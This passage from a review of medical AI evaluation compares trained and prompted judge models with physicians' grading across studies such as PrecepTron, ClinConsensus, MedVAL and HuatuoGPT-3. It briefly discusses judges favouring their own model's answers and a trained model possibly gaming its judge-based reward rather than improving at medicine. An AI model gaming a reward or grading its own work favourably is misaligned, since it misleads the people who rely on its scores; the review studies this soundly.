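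The second measure, quadratic-weighted kappa, is more informative here. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point miss counts 16 times as much as a one-point miss. But it isn't comparable with every kappa in the original studies. Physicians using the Landmark rubric have a kappa of 0.92 in GRAND-ROUNDS, against 0.66 in Goh and colleagues and 0.42 in Brodeur and colleagues. The 0.42 figure comes from six answers, nearly all with close to full marks, and it uses linear weights, which penalize large misses less.

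### How prompted judges compared

Before training anything, Buckley and colleagues had eight general-purpose models grade the answers using the published rubrics. The table shows accuracy, with kappa in brackets, for the three proprietary models, Qwen3-32B before training, and PrecepTron. The physicians' column shows how well physicians agreed with one another on answers that at least two of them graded.

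| Task | Physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEJM conferences | 92% (0.68) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) |
| Landmark | 67% (0.92) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) |
| Grey Matters | 95% (0.90) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) |
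| NEJM Healer | 77% (0.83) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) |
| Emergency room | 88% (0.66) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) |

The prompted judges differed most on the Landmark cases. Grading the same answers by the same rubric, Gemini gave an average of 74% of the points, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A score counts as accurate only if it is within 10 percentage points of the physicians' score, so Claude's average shortfall of 17 points is enough to explain most of its low accuracy.

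No single correction would fix a judge on every task. Claude was the strictest of the three on the NEJM cases, where it gave 71% of the points and the physicians gave 88%, but it was more lenient than the physicians on the emergency cases (82% to 78%). Within a single task, though, adding a constant to the judge's scores might remove much of the gap. That would need only a few physician scores and no training, so it would have been a useful comparison for PrecepTron.

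*Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (2026) also found that prompted judges were strict when scoring 40 transcripts of Japanese trainee doctors interviewing patients. The average score was 5.18 from clinical educators, 4.09 from Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.68 from GPT-5.2. A developer therefore can't assume that prompted judges are lenient, although Afrasyab's four judges mostly erred that way.

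Buckley and colleagues also averaged the three proprietary judges' scores. PrecepTron beat this panel on the NEJM cases (92% to 83%) and the Landmark cases (61% to 44%) and matched it on the other three tasks. On the Landmark cases the panel did much worse than Gemini alone because the other two judges were much stricter.

Other studies have found that some judges favor answers written by their own model, which could also distort the scores. To test this, Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each answer the cases in four of the tasks and grade all the answers. They found no systematic self-preference. They left out the emergency cases because they could not send the patients' case text to outside companies. There is less evidence for some tasks than for others, with 143 NEJM cases but only six Landmark cases.

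### The training recipe

Buckley and colleagues first split the data by case, so that all the answers about one patient were used either for training or for testing. Otherwise the judge could memorize a patient's diagnosis during training and then appear to grade new answers about the same patient well. They trained on 20% of the cases in each task, or on two cases if the task had fewer than ten, which gave between 2 and 46 training cases per task.

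The two Landmark training cases came with 93 graded answers, because many physicians and models had answered the same questions. This is still little data by earlier standards. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* used 1,150 graded hospital notes to develop automated graders for parts of the R-IDEA rubric.

A training example uses the reconciled score when the physicians had resolved their disagreement over an answer. If several physicians had graded an answer without agreeing on a score, the example uses one of their scores, chosen at random. The training target is only the score, so the judge has to infer the physicians' reasons from the examples.

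High scores are much more common than low ones, so a judge could learn to give high scores to everything. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues used balanced resampling. They sorted the examples into three groups by whether the score fell in the bottom, middle or top third of the scale. They then repeated examples in the smaller groups until each group either matched the largest or reached five times its original size.

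Suppose a task has 60 high scores, 20 middle scores and 5 low scores. Copying answers raises the middle group to 60. The low group would need 12 copies of each answer to reach 60, but the cap stops it at 25. Low scores then make up about 17% of the training examples, up from 6%. Without the cap, the five low-scoring answers would have as much influence as the 60 high-scoring ones, and the judge might learn their accidental features.

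The training uses LoRA, with a separate set of added matrices, called an adapter, for each rubric. The two tasks that use the Bond scale share an adapter, so PrecepTron has four adapters for five tasks. Buckley and colleagues attached them to all the main weight matrices in every layer, with a rank of 16, a scaling factor of 32 and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They went through the examples three times in batches of four. The 93 Landmark answers would give about 70 adapter updates, before counting the repeats. The researchers think such short training helps prevent overfitting because it limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

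### What the training changed

Training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the NEJM cases it rose from 82% to 92%, and on the Landmark cases from 46% to 61%. PrecepTron's accuracy matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with one another on three tasks. As with JHealthBench-L, this comparison favors the judge because it only has to match reconciled or average scores.

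PrecepTron's advantage over prompting a stronger model is small. Without tuning, Gemini reached 68% accuracy on the Landmark cases and the same kappa as PrecepTron. Claude had a higher kappa than PrecepTron on three of the other four tasks, all but the NEJM conferences, though only by 0.01 on NEJM Healer. Averaged over all five tasks, PrecepTron had 81% accuracy and a kappa of 0.74, compared with 79% and 0.75 for Gemini.

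However, a hospital could not have known beforehand that Gemini would do so well, since Claude and GPT-5 averaged only 72% and 70%. Finding the best prompted judge takes physician scores too, and the hospital could use those same scores to train its own judge. The strongest argument for PrecepTron may therefore be that it brings a small, private model up to roughly the level of the best large one.

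On the emergency cases, accuracy rose from 87% to 91%, but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, lower than for any of the three proprietary judges. Accuracy counts a two-point miss the same as a five-point miss, so PrecepTron may have had fewer but larger misses. Kappa can also fall if a judge's scores vary less. Larger misses would matter to a hospital using PrecepTron to find dangerous diagnostic errors, because it most needs to avoid giving a 5 to a list that deserves a 0.

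Only four Landmark cases and three Grey Matters cases remained for testing. The 185 held-out Landmark answers are all about the same four patients, so PrecepTron might do much better or worse on a fifth. The published margins of error don't reflect this uncertainty, because Buckley and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual answers (or, for Grey Matters, each respondent's total for a case). This method measures how much the results would vary with other answers about the same patients.

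To see how much balanced resampling contributed, the researchers also trained the judge without it, repeating each version with three random seeds (the starting points for the random parts of training). Without resampling, the judge tended to give the most common scores, and its average kappa on NEJM Healer fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while its accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%.

On the other four tasks, resampling changed kappa by no more than 0.02, and accuracy was slightly higher without it on three of them. The random seed also mattered on NEJM Healer. The released version of PrecepTron has a kappa of 0.80 on that task, while the average across three seeds is 0.72. Someone who trained the model the same way should expect a result closer to the average.

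A judge could also learn to recognize AI-written answers, which usually scored well, and reward their style. Buckley and colleagues retrained the Landmark adapter on only human-written answers, compared the two versions' scores, and found no sign of this shortcut.

Two other methods used the physicians' scores to change the prompt instead of the model's weights. In few-shot prompting, Qwen3-32B received five graded answers along with the rubric. This helped on some tasks but lowered accuracy on NEJM Healer from 76% to 67%. The other method, GEPA, automatically writes new versions of the instructions and keeps the one that produces scores closest to the physicians'. It lowered accuracy on Grey Matters from 72% to 63%.

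These results favor fine-tuning, but only for Qwen3-32B. Buckley and colleagues did not give graded examples to Claude, Gemini or GPT-5, which might have made better use of them. GEPA also needs some training cases for writing instructions and others for choosing among them. On the smallest tasks it had only one of each, and instructions that suit one patient's case can easily fail on the next.

### Repeating five published studies

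Buckley and colleagues next had PrecepTron regrade the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases they had used for training. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, had tested GPT-4 on NEJM cases. According to OR Manager, GPT-4's first choice was correct in 39% of 70 cases, and its list of diagnoses included the correct one in 64%. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The other three were the study that supplied the Grey Matters answers, a comparison of a chatbot with physicians on NEJM Healer, and the emergency-room experiment.

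PrecepTron's scores showed the same main patterns as the physicians' in all five studies. This is evidence that the physicians graded consistently enough for a model to learn their standard from some cases and apply it to others. If the physicians' scores had been mostly noise, PrecepTron's scores would probably not have shown the same patterns.

The regrading can't show whether the physicians' standard was right, because PrecepTron learned that standard from them. If the physicians gave long answers too much credit, PrecepTron will have learned to do the same, and its scores will seem to confirm the original result. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this and note that regrading does not repeat the randomized comparisons between groups of physicians.

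In the NEJM Healer study, median R-IDEA scores were 10 for the chatbot, 9 for senior physicians and 8 for residents (doctors still in training), according to MDedge's *AI surpasses Harvard docs clinical reasoning test*. But 13.8% of the chatbot's responses contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 2.8% of the residents'. The chatbot could score higher despite making more errors because the rubric mostly measures how fully a note explains its reasoning. A judge trained on R-IDEA scores will also rank the chatbot above the residents.

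The graders and the developers also overlap. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the emergency-room study, names Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman as the graders of its NEJM, Landmark and emergency answers. Both also co-wrote the PrecepTron paper and the 2023 study of GPT-4. A stronger test would train a second judge on scores from specialists or from another hospital and check whether the five results still hold. Buckley and colleagues suggest using their method to exchange panels in this way.

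They also describe the emergency-room result more weakly than the original paper did, saying that o1 was on par with the physicians at every stage. Brodeur and colleagues reported that o1 did significantly better at the first two of three stages. On arrival, for example, it gave an exact or very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The regrading reproduces the rise in accuracy as more information becomes available, but that finding is less contested than the claim that the model beat the physicians.

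### High scores from the first sentences

PrecepTron also makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, more than any group of physicians would have time to read. Buckley and colleagues used it to test how much of a case GPT-5 needs. They gave the model the first 10 tokens of a case (a token is a word or part of one), then the first 20, and so on up to 1,000 tokens or the end of the case, and PrecepTron graded the answer at each length. The 50 NEJM cases in this test were from 2025 or later, so they could not have been in GPT-5's training data.

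Given 50 tokens or fewer of an NEJM case, about 40 words out of a typical 1,080, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of cases. This fell to 14% with a list of three and 12% with a single diagnosis, so most of its success on so little text depended on the long list.

In one case, the only information given to GPT-5 was that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted to the hospital. Its first suggestion, a rare brain inflammation linked to ovarian tumors, was correct. The journal tends to publish unusual cases, so a model can sometimes guess well from age and sex alone by suggesting rare diseases that affect young women. Such guesses would be much less useful in a clinic, where most patients have common illnesses.

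GPT-5 did even better on the other two tasks. Within 50 tokens, it reached at least 80% of the points on all four held-out Landmark cases and on four of five Grey Matters questions. Three of those Grey Matters questions took no more than 10 tokens. The Grey Matters questions often include the key facts about the patient. One asks whether to drain fluid from the abdomen and chest of a woman with cirrhosis, and a well-informed model can answer it in general terms without reading the rest of her case.

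The Landmark results are harder to justify. In one case, GPT-5 had been given little more than the fact that a 63-year-old woman felt increasingly tired. It suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. She had pernicious anemia, which was not on the list, yet the answer earned at least 80% of the points. GPT-5 named the correct disease in only one of the four cases. Buckley and colleagues blame the rubric, which rewards well-organized reasoning and can give 17 of 19 points to an answer with the wrong final diagnosis.

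But PrecepTron may also have been too lenient. In one NEJM case, GPT-5 was given a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and suggested three explanations involving an abnormal heart rhythm. Her diagnosis was an opening between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of treatment for atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave the list a 5, although the diagnosis was not on it. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned the physicians' leniency. A success rate of 14% on 50 cases means seven successes, so even one such error matters. PrecepTron was also tuned on answers to fuller cases, and no physicians checked its scores on the fragments by grading a sample of those answers.

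Independent evidence that the rubrics reward long lists comes from *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the emergency-room study and its companion experiments by the Substack writer allenlimd. It examines a Grey Matters question about unexplained weight loss. The question's checklist has 22 items worth 19 points in total and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A physician who orders only the most useful tests will therefore score lower than a model that lists everything.

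A stricter rubric can produce much lower scores. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a Mass General Brigham study that tested 21 models on 29 cases, revealing each case in stages. Medical students graded the answers against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, when only fully correct answers counted, every model failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses. The models and cases differ from those in GRAND-ROUNDS, but the gap is too large to ignore when interpreting a high Bond score.

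Buckley and colleagues recommend that future tests reveal information gradually and credit models that revise their first impression appropriately. PrecepTron was not trained to grade such revisions. By the researchers' own advice, physicians would need to score perhaps 50 to 100 answers under the new rubric, including many bad ones, before anyone used it for this.

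## How ClinConsensus trained a judge on physicians' criterion decisions

PrecepTron learned from total scores, so it had to infer what the physicians had rewarded. A verdict on a single criterion is more informative because it shows what the physician was looking for and whether the answer contained it. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on more than 50,000 such verdicts.

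ClinConsensus is a Chinese medical benchmark, first released in March 2026, with 2,500 cases from 36 specialties. The person asking is a health professional in about 60% of the cases and a patient, relative or other layperson in the rest.

### How physicians wrote the criteria

Each case has 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. A team of 141 physicians wrote and checked the cases, spending about 8 hours on an easy case and about 16 on a hard one. The work took nearly 30,000 hours in total and cost roughly 1.6 million yuan.

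A physician other than the author reviewed each case, but the depth of review varied widely. In the largest group, about 1,800 cases, senior physicians audited 10% to 30% in depth. In another group of about 500, reviewers checked the medical content of about 80%.

The criteria reflect guidelines and local practice. The physicians worked from a list of 73 general expectations, several of them specific to China. For example, an answer should prefer Chinese guidelines to foreign ones and should not recommend drugs that China's regulator has not approved. One sample case describes a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure who wakes at night sweating, with chest pain. Guidelines call for urgent referral, an ECG and a troponin test, so the criteria for this case include treating it as an emergency and proposing a substantive workup.

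The judge never receives the guideline itself. GPT-5.1, the benchmark's prompted judge, is instructed to fail an answer whose drugs or doses conflict with "current medical knowledge", in practice whatever it learned in training. Some criteria also cover whether an answer points to a traceable source. The judge can detect that an answer names a guideline, but it has no text to check the citation against.

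Equal weights are questionable because an answer that fails to treat the man's chest pain as an emergency loses one point in 30, the same as one that omits follow-up advice. With HealthBench's points, physicians can at least mark some failures as worse than others.

### Training on 12 models and testing on 11

The trained judge is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It was trained to predict the physicians' verdict from the conversation, one answer and one criterion. Zheng and colleagues adjusted all of the model's roughly 8 billion weights instead of using LoRA, and they had far more data than PrecepTron's developers did. The 52,209 training decisions equal about 1,740 fully graded answers, since each answer yields up to 30 decisions.

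ClinConsensus trained its judge on decisions about answers from 12 models and tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models. Each model has a recognizable style, and some models are better than others, so a judge could learn that answers with a certain layout usually pass. It would then look accurate on further answers from the same model. But a benchmark is mainly for grading models that come out later, so the judge has to work on styles that were not in its training data.

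The split does not test how well the judge applies new criteria. The physicians graded answers from 23 models to the same 250 cases, and the groups of 12 and 11 models in the split account for all 23. The judge was therefore probably trained on nearly all of the test criteria, each paired with about seven different answers on average. It could have learned how strictly physicians read a particular criterion, or just that answers rarely meet it. PrecepTron's developers split their data by case instead. Neither split tests the judge on new models answering new cases, which would be needed to cover both risks.

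### Agreement with two groups of physicians

Two groups of physicians graded the test answers independently. One had 90 members, 80 of them residents. The other was more senior, with 45 physicians and no residents. The table gives each judge's macro F1 against each group's grades.

| Judge | One group | The other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
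| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |

The macro F1 between the two groups of ClinConsensus physicians averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837. The groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria "met", and with verdicts so evenly divided, that average means they agreed on about 77% of decisions. HealthBench's physicians agreed about as often (77.5%), but their macro F1 was lower, at 0.67, mostly because their verdicts were less evenly divided.

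The trained judge agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. This is a fairer comparison than the one for JHealthBench-L, because nobody had reconciled the verdicts first. But the judge had probably trained on verdicts about the same criteria, perhaps by the same physicians, whereas neither group had seen how the other graded. The result shows that the judge can apply a known set of criteria about as these physicians would, but it is weaker evidence of how well the judge would grade the benchmark's other 2,250 cases.

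The groups disagree partly about how explicit an answer has to be. In one case, a patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a sensible overview of the likely causes and warning signs. The groups gave opposite verdicts on most of the criteria for that answer, with a macro F1 of only 0.253. Many of those criteria asked for specifics, such as the threshold for calling an ambulance, and it is defensible either to accept or to reject general advice on such a point. The groups agreed much more closely on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case, with a macro F1 of 0.921.

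GPT-5.1 applied the strict reading, marking only 36.9% of criteria "met". That rate and its macro F1 imply that about four in five of its errors came from being too strict. Its prompt probably contributed, with instructions to "evaluate strictly" and to fail an answer that misses any part of a criterion. A more lenient prompt might have closed some of the gap with physicians without any training. GPT-5.1's strictness may also explain why an untrained 8B model matched physicians slightly better than it did.

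### Why GPT-5.1 still does the main scoring

Despite these results, the benchmark's main scores come from GPT-5.1, and the trained judge serves as a cross-check. In an earlier version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues divided the roles by capability and cost, with a large proprietary model providing the best grading and a small open one approximating it cheaply. The agreement figures supported that division at the time, because their 8B judge agreed with physicians slightly less than GPT-5.1 did (0.765 versus 0.775). The current figures no longer support it.

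There are still reasons to use GPT-5.1 as a judge. Nobody has shown that the trained judge keeps its advantage on the 2,250 cases whose criteria it never saw, and GPT-5.1 was not tuned to any of the cases. Also, if a judge is equally strict with every model, its strictness does little to distort their ranking.

GPT-5.1 isn't equally strict with every model, though. When GPT-5.1 and the trained judge graded the 11 test models, both ranked GPT-5.2 first, but the Spearman correlation between their rankings was only 0.79. The published figures imply that they put 10 of the 55 pairs of models in opposite orders. Qwen3.5 Plus made the top three only under the trained judge, which is a Qwen model. Whether the trained judge favors Qwen models or corrects GPT-5.1's errors can't be determined from the ranks alone.

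GPT-5.1 is hard to defend as the main judge for the scores, as opposed to the ranking. Readers will take the best model's score of 52.1% of criteria met as a measure of medical quality, but physicians would probably have given a noticeably higher figure. Publishing both judges' scores would help. Having physicians grade answers to a few dozen cases outside the original 250 would also help, by showing whether the trained judge should be the main one.

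### The threshold score

ClinConsensus reports a second number besides the share of criteria met. Zheng and colleagues argue that an answer meeting only a few criteria has little clinical value, and that an average gives it credit anyway. Their Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score, or CACS, gives no credit below a threshold k:

CACS@k = 100 × Σᵢ max(0, sᵢ − k + 1) / (n(N − k + 1))

Here sᵢ is the number of criteria that answer i meets, N is 30, n is the number of answers, and k is 10. An answer that meets 15 criteria scores (15 − 9)/21, or 28.6%. One that meets 10 scores 4.8%, and one that meets 9 scores 0%.

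The threshold comes from physicians' own answers to the cases, which met an average of 10.19 criteria, or 34%. All 11 models did better, meeting 39.6% to 52.1%. As with the Grey Matters checklist on weight loss, answers score higher for being complete, while a physician writing to a patient or colleague picks out what matters most, so the 34% doesn't mean that physicians got two thirds of each case wrong.

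The physicians' low average also makes the threshold hard to interpret. Since 10 is close to that average, many of the physicians' answers must fall below it and score zero. The earlier version of the paper set the threshold at 7 because that was the physicians' average when GPT-5.1 graded their answers to 250 cases. The rise from 7 to 10 is about what one would expect if physicians replaced GPT-5.1 as graders. If that is the reason, GPT-5.1 now grades models against a threshold based on physicians' more lenient grading.

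CACS@10 ranks the 11 models in the same order as the plain share of criteria met. Zheng and colleagues emphasize that it is 19 to 22 points lower than that share and call the difference a coverage gap. Most of the gap comes from how CACS@10 is calculated. A model that met exactly 52.1% of the criteria on every case would have a CACS@10 of 31.6%, 20.5 points lower, even with no answers below the threshold.

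The formula can also reward erratic models, which is a serious flaw in a measure that is supposed to reflect dependable clinical value. Suppose one model meets 12 criteria on every case, and another meets 20 on half the cases and 4 on the rest. Both average 12, but the steady model scores 14.3% and the erratic one 26.2%.

### Judges trained on another model's verdicts

Few projects can pay physicians for tens of thousands of verdicts, and the usual substitute is to train the judge on another model's verdicts, which is called distillation. The earlier ClinConsensus judge was trained partly this way, on a mix of HealthBench verdicts on which two physicians had agreed and verdicts from a prompted model. As noted above, that judge fell slightly short of GPT-5.1, while the later one, trained on physicians' verdicts, beat GPT-5.1 by 0.065 and 0.070. This suggests that physicians' verdicts are worth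 paying for. But the later judge was also trained on answers to what were probably the test cases, so physicians' verdicts may account for only part of the gain.

MedVAL does without physicians' labels altogether. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, had GPT-4o write medical texts, such as answers to questions about medication, and then write damaged versions with errors of a chosen severity. GPT-4o next rated both versions without knowing the intended severity. The researchers kept a pair only if the ratings fitted the plan closely enough, according to this score:

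M = 1 − [c² + (d − δ)² + (d − c − δ)²] / 6

The intended severity δ takes one of four values from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), c is the rating of the clean text, and d is the rating of the damaged text. A pair is kept if it scores at least 0.9. Suppose GPT-4o inserts a high-risk error and rates the clean text 0. If it rates the error as moderate risk (0.67), the pair scores 0.96 and is kept. If it rates the error as low risk (0.33), the pair scores 0.85 and is discarded. About 57% of the pairs were kept.

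The test labels came from 12 physicians, who graded 840 texts on the same four levels. Their agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.848), though only 90 texts had more than one grader. Training raised the macro F1 of Qwen3-4B, a model half the size of the ClinConsensus judge, from 0.428 to 0.527 overall and from 0.357 to 0.557 on answers to medication questions. GPT-4o, its teacher model, scored 0.545 overall without tuning.

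Most of the paper's more striking gain, a rise in average F1 from 66% to 83% at telling safe texts from unsafe ones, comes from one very weak model that started at 15%. Without that model, the average rises from 79% to 83%. For Qwen3-4B, the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, and the share of unsafe texts it missed rose slightly, from 14% to 16%. When the researchers tuned GPT-4o on the same data, its miss rate rose from 17% to 21%. A hospital that wants a judge to catch dangerous texts might reasonably prefer the untuned versions.

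MedVAL's filter may be part of the reason. It removes errors that GPT-4o planted but then failed to identify as serious, which are the most important ones for training a safety judge. The remaining examples reflect what GPT-4o counts as a medical error. The test texts came from the same kind of instructions, so they can't fully show what happens with errors that arise naturally. Aali and colleagues acknowledge this concern and point to gains on kinds of text absent from training.

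Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried even smaller judges, mostly on science questions. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with its weights unchanged, a question, an answer and a criterion. They then trained a linear classifier, or "probe", to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal activations after the last word, rather than asking the model for its own. On medical questions the probe reached a macro F1 of 0.782, or 0.718 when trained only on science. Both figures measure agreement with GPT-4o. No doctor graded the medical answers, so if the probe copies a GPT-4o mistake, it is scored as correct.

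Such small judges are meant to serve as reward models, where computing time matters because training requires a huge number of verdicts. With the probe as reward model, a science-answering model's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts took almost 11 times as much computing time and raised the score only to 0.594. GPT-4o also graded the final answers, and because the probe had learned from GPT-4o, those scores were not an independent test. As a partial check, members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained model's answer in 72.

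A more accurate judge did not always make a better reward model. The 8B probe matched GPT-4o more closely than the 1.7B probe on fixed answers (0.864 versus 0.835), yet the model trained with it reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly all of the model's answers similar scores, which would leave little signal for training. Agreement with experts, the usual test of a judge, may be a poor guide to choosing a reward model.

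In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts and used it to reward a medical model's answers to open questions. GPT-5 Chat had written the questions and criteria from published case reports. One doctor checked 200 criterion decisions on the trained model's answers. The 8B judge had a kappa of 0.62 with the doctor, and GPT-4.1 had 0.72. With one doctor and 200 decisions, each figure could easily be off by 0.1, but one would expect a small model that copies a larger one to agree less with the doctor.

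The 8B judge was also more lenient than its teacher. On HealthBench it gave the trained model 70.7, compared with 67.2 from GPT-4.1 and 65.1 from GPT-5 Chat. The model's gains were similar under all three judges, at 22.2, 21.3 and 23.3 points, so there is little sign that it mainly learned to exploit the 8B judge, which should have produced a much larger gain under that judge. The comparison can't detect a weakness that all three judges share, such as favoring long and thorough answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that model-based grading can't fully prevent a model from gaming its reward.

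The largest HuatuoGPT-3 model, with 27 billion weights, scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 62.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On MedXpertQA, a difficult multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, it scored 48.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.4. The lower exam score may be due to the model's small size, which limits how much knowledge it can hold. But the results are also consistent with the model having become better at meeting written criteria than at medicine. Only having clinicians grade its answers directly could show which explanation is right.

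## Specialists and prompted judges on clinical questions

A judge model can check whether an answer meets written criteria, but a doctor with a patient waiting may care about other things. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), specialists compared answers to questions that physicians had asked in practice, and three prompted judges then made the same comparisons.

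Feng and colleagues took 620 questions that US physicians had sent during one week in June 2026 to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, and lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. One physician asked how soon after delivery to repeat a blood sugar test in patients with prediabetes. The answers came from OpenEvidence and from three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

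In all, 149 practicing physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers to questions from their own specialties, without knowing which tools had produced the answers. They judged which answer was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

### Agreeing on the winner but not the ranking

The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five dimensions. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won nearly as often as they lost, with differences of −1.5 and −2.1 points.

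Feng and colleagues compared the judges' rankings with the physicians' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of tool pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. Four tools make six pairs, so the five dimensions give 30 pairs. The last column shows how many of those each average tau implies, assuming no ties.

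| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

The judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best tool, but this determines the order of only the three pairs that include that tool. A judge could name the right winner, rank the other three tools in reverse order, and still have a tau of 0. Such a judge would help a hospital that wants the best of these four tools, but not a hospital choosing among the three general-purpose models.

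GPT-5.5 must have ranked another tool above OpenEvidence, the physicians' top choice, on at least one dimension, because its tau there was below 0. A judge that agrees with the physicians on the top tool can't have a negative tau. GPT-5.5 also rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. This self-preference can't explain its whole result, because moving one tool from last place to first, with the others left in order, reverses three pairs and gives a tau of 0. GPT-5.5 must also have ranked the other tools differently from the physicians.

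These taus are rough because the physicians ranked some models almost equally. They barely separated Claude and Gemini on accuracy, for example, yet reversing the two would lower tau by 0.33. Still, a judge that reversed only those two on every dimension would have a tau of 0.67, well above that of any judge here.

The judges also reported larger margins than the physicians did. The judges' prompt probably contributed, since it reserved ties for "genuinely indistinguishable" answers. When physicians compared Claude with Gemini on accuracy, they called about 45% of pairs equal.

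The physicians are also an imperfect standard. When two of them rated the same pair, their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. Length may also have influenced them. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy margin was −23 points when its answer was shorter and +2 when it was longer. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent self-preference could therefore come from correctly rating its short answers as accurate.

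OpenEvidence recruited and paid the physicians, and only 149 of the 12,000 it emailed completed the survey. This casts more doubt on the claim that OpenEvidence is the best tool than on the comparison between physicians and judge models, because the models graded the same pairs. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study in which 12 physicians preferred general-purpose tools to specialized ones, including OpenEvidence, so groups of experts can disagree even about which tool is best.

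### Leniency when information is missing

A ranking doesn't show whether any of the answers is safe enough to use. Afrasyab's study of cut-off messages comes closer to showing this. In it, judges were mostly more lenient than clinicians about whether a reply showed suitable caution. The table counts each judge's lenient and strict errors on the 50 replies that people also graded.

| Judge | Errors against the stricter clinician (lenient / strict) | Against the more lenient clinician | Against a majority that includes the author |
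| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 / 1 | 9 / 2 | 16 / 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 / 2 | 8 / 3 | 16 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 / 2 | 8 / 7 | 12 / 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 / 2 | 5 / 7 | 10 / 4 |

The last column should be read with some caution because Afrasyab, a physician and the study's only author, was one of its three graders. Afrasyab agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority verdict mostly matches that clinician's. The two independent clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of replies (kappa 0.47). GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both.

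The sample is small, with 50 replies to only 33 different messages. GPT-5.5's approval rate was 14 percentage points higher than the more lenient clinician's, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 points.

The criterion leaves room for disagreement. A reply passes if it acknowledges that information is missing, expresses uncertainty or asks a question, rather than answering confidently. One message broke off after "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini noted that the question was incomplete, guessed the rest and firmly advised against using cocaine. A clinician who wants the model to ask first would fail this reply, while one who accepts sensible provisional advice might pass it. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may have followed different but defensible policies.

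Cutting messages automatically also produced some poor tests. Afrasyab counted 14 of the 33 messages as still answerable after the cut, and 7 as administrative or rewriting tasks. These poor tests don't explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between the judges and the majority of graders grew from 21 points to 29 on the 28 replies to clinical messages that really lacked information.

### Judges that almost never abstain

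Judges came closer to physicians on a much narrower task. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used 3,800 flashcards that German medical students study for their state exam, each with one missing word or phrase. Five models filled in the gaps, and ten physicians and nine judges marked the answers as correct or incorrect. The physicians and judges could all see the flashcard's own answer.

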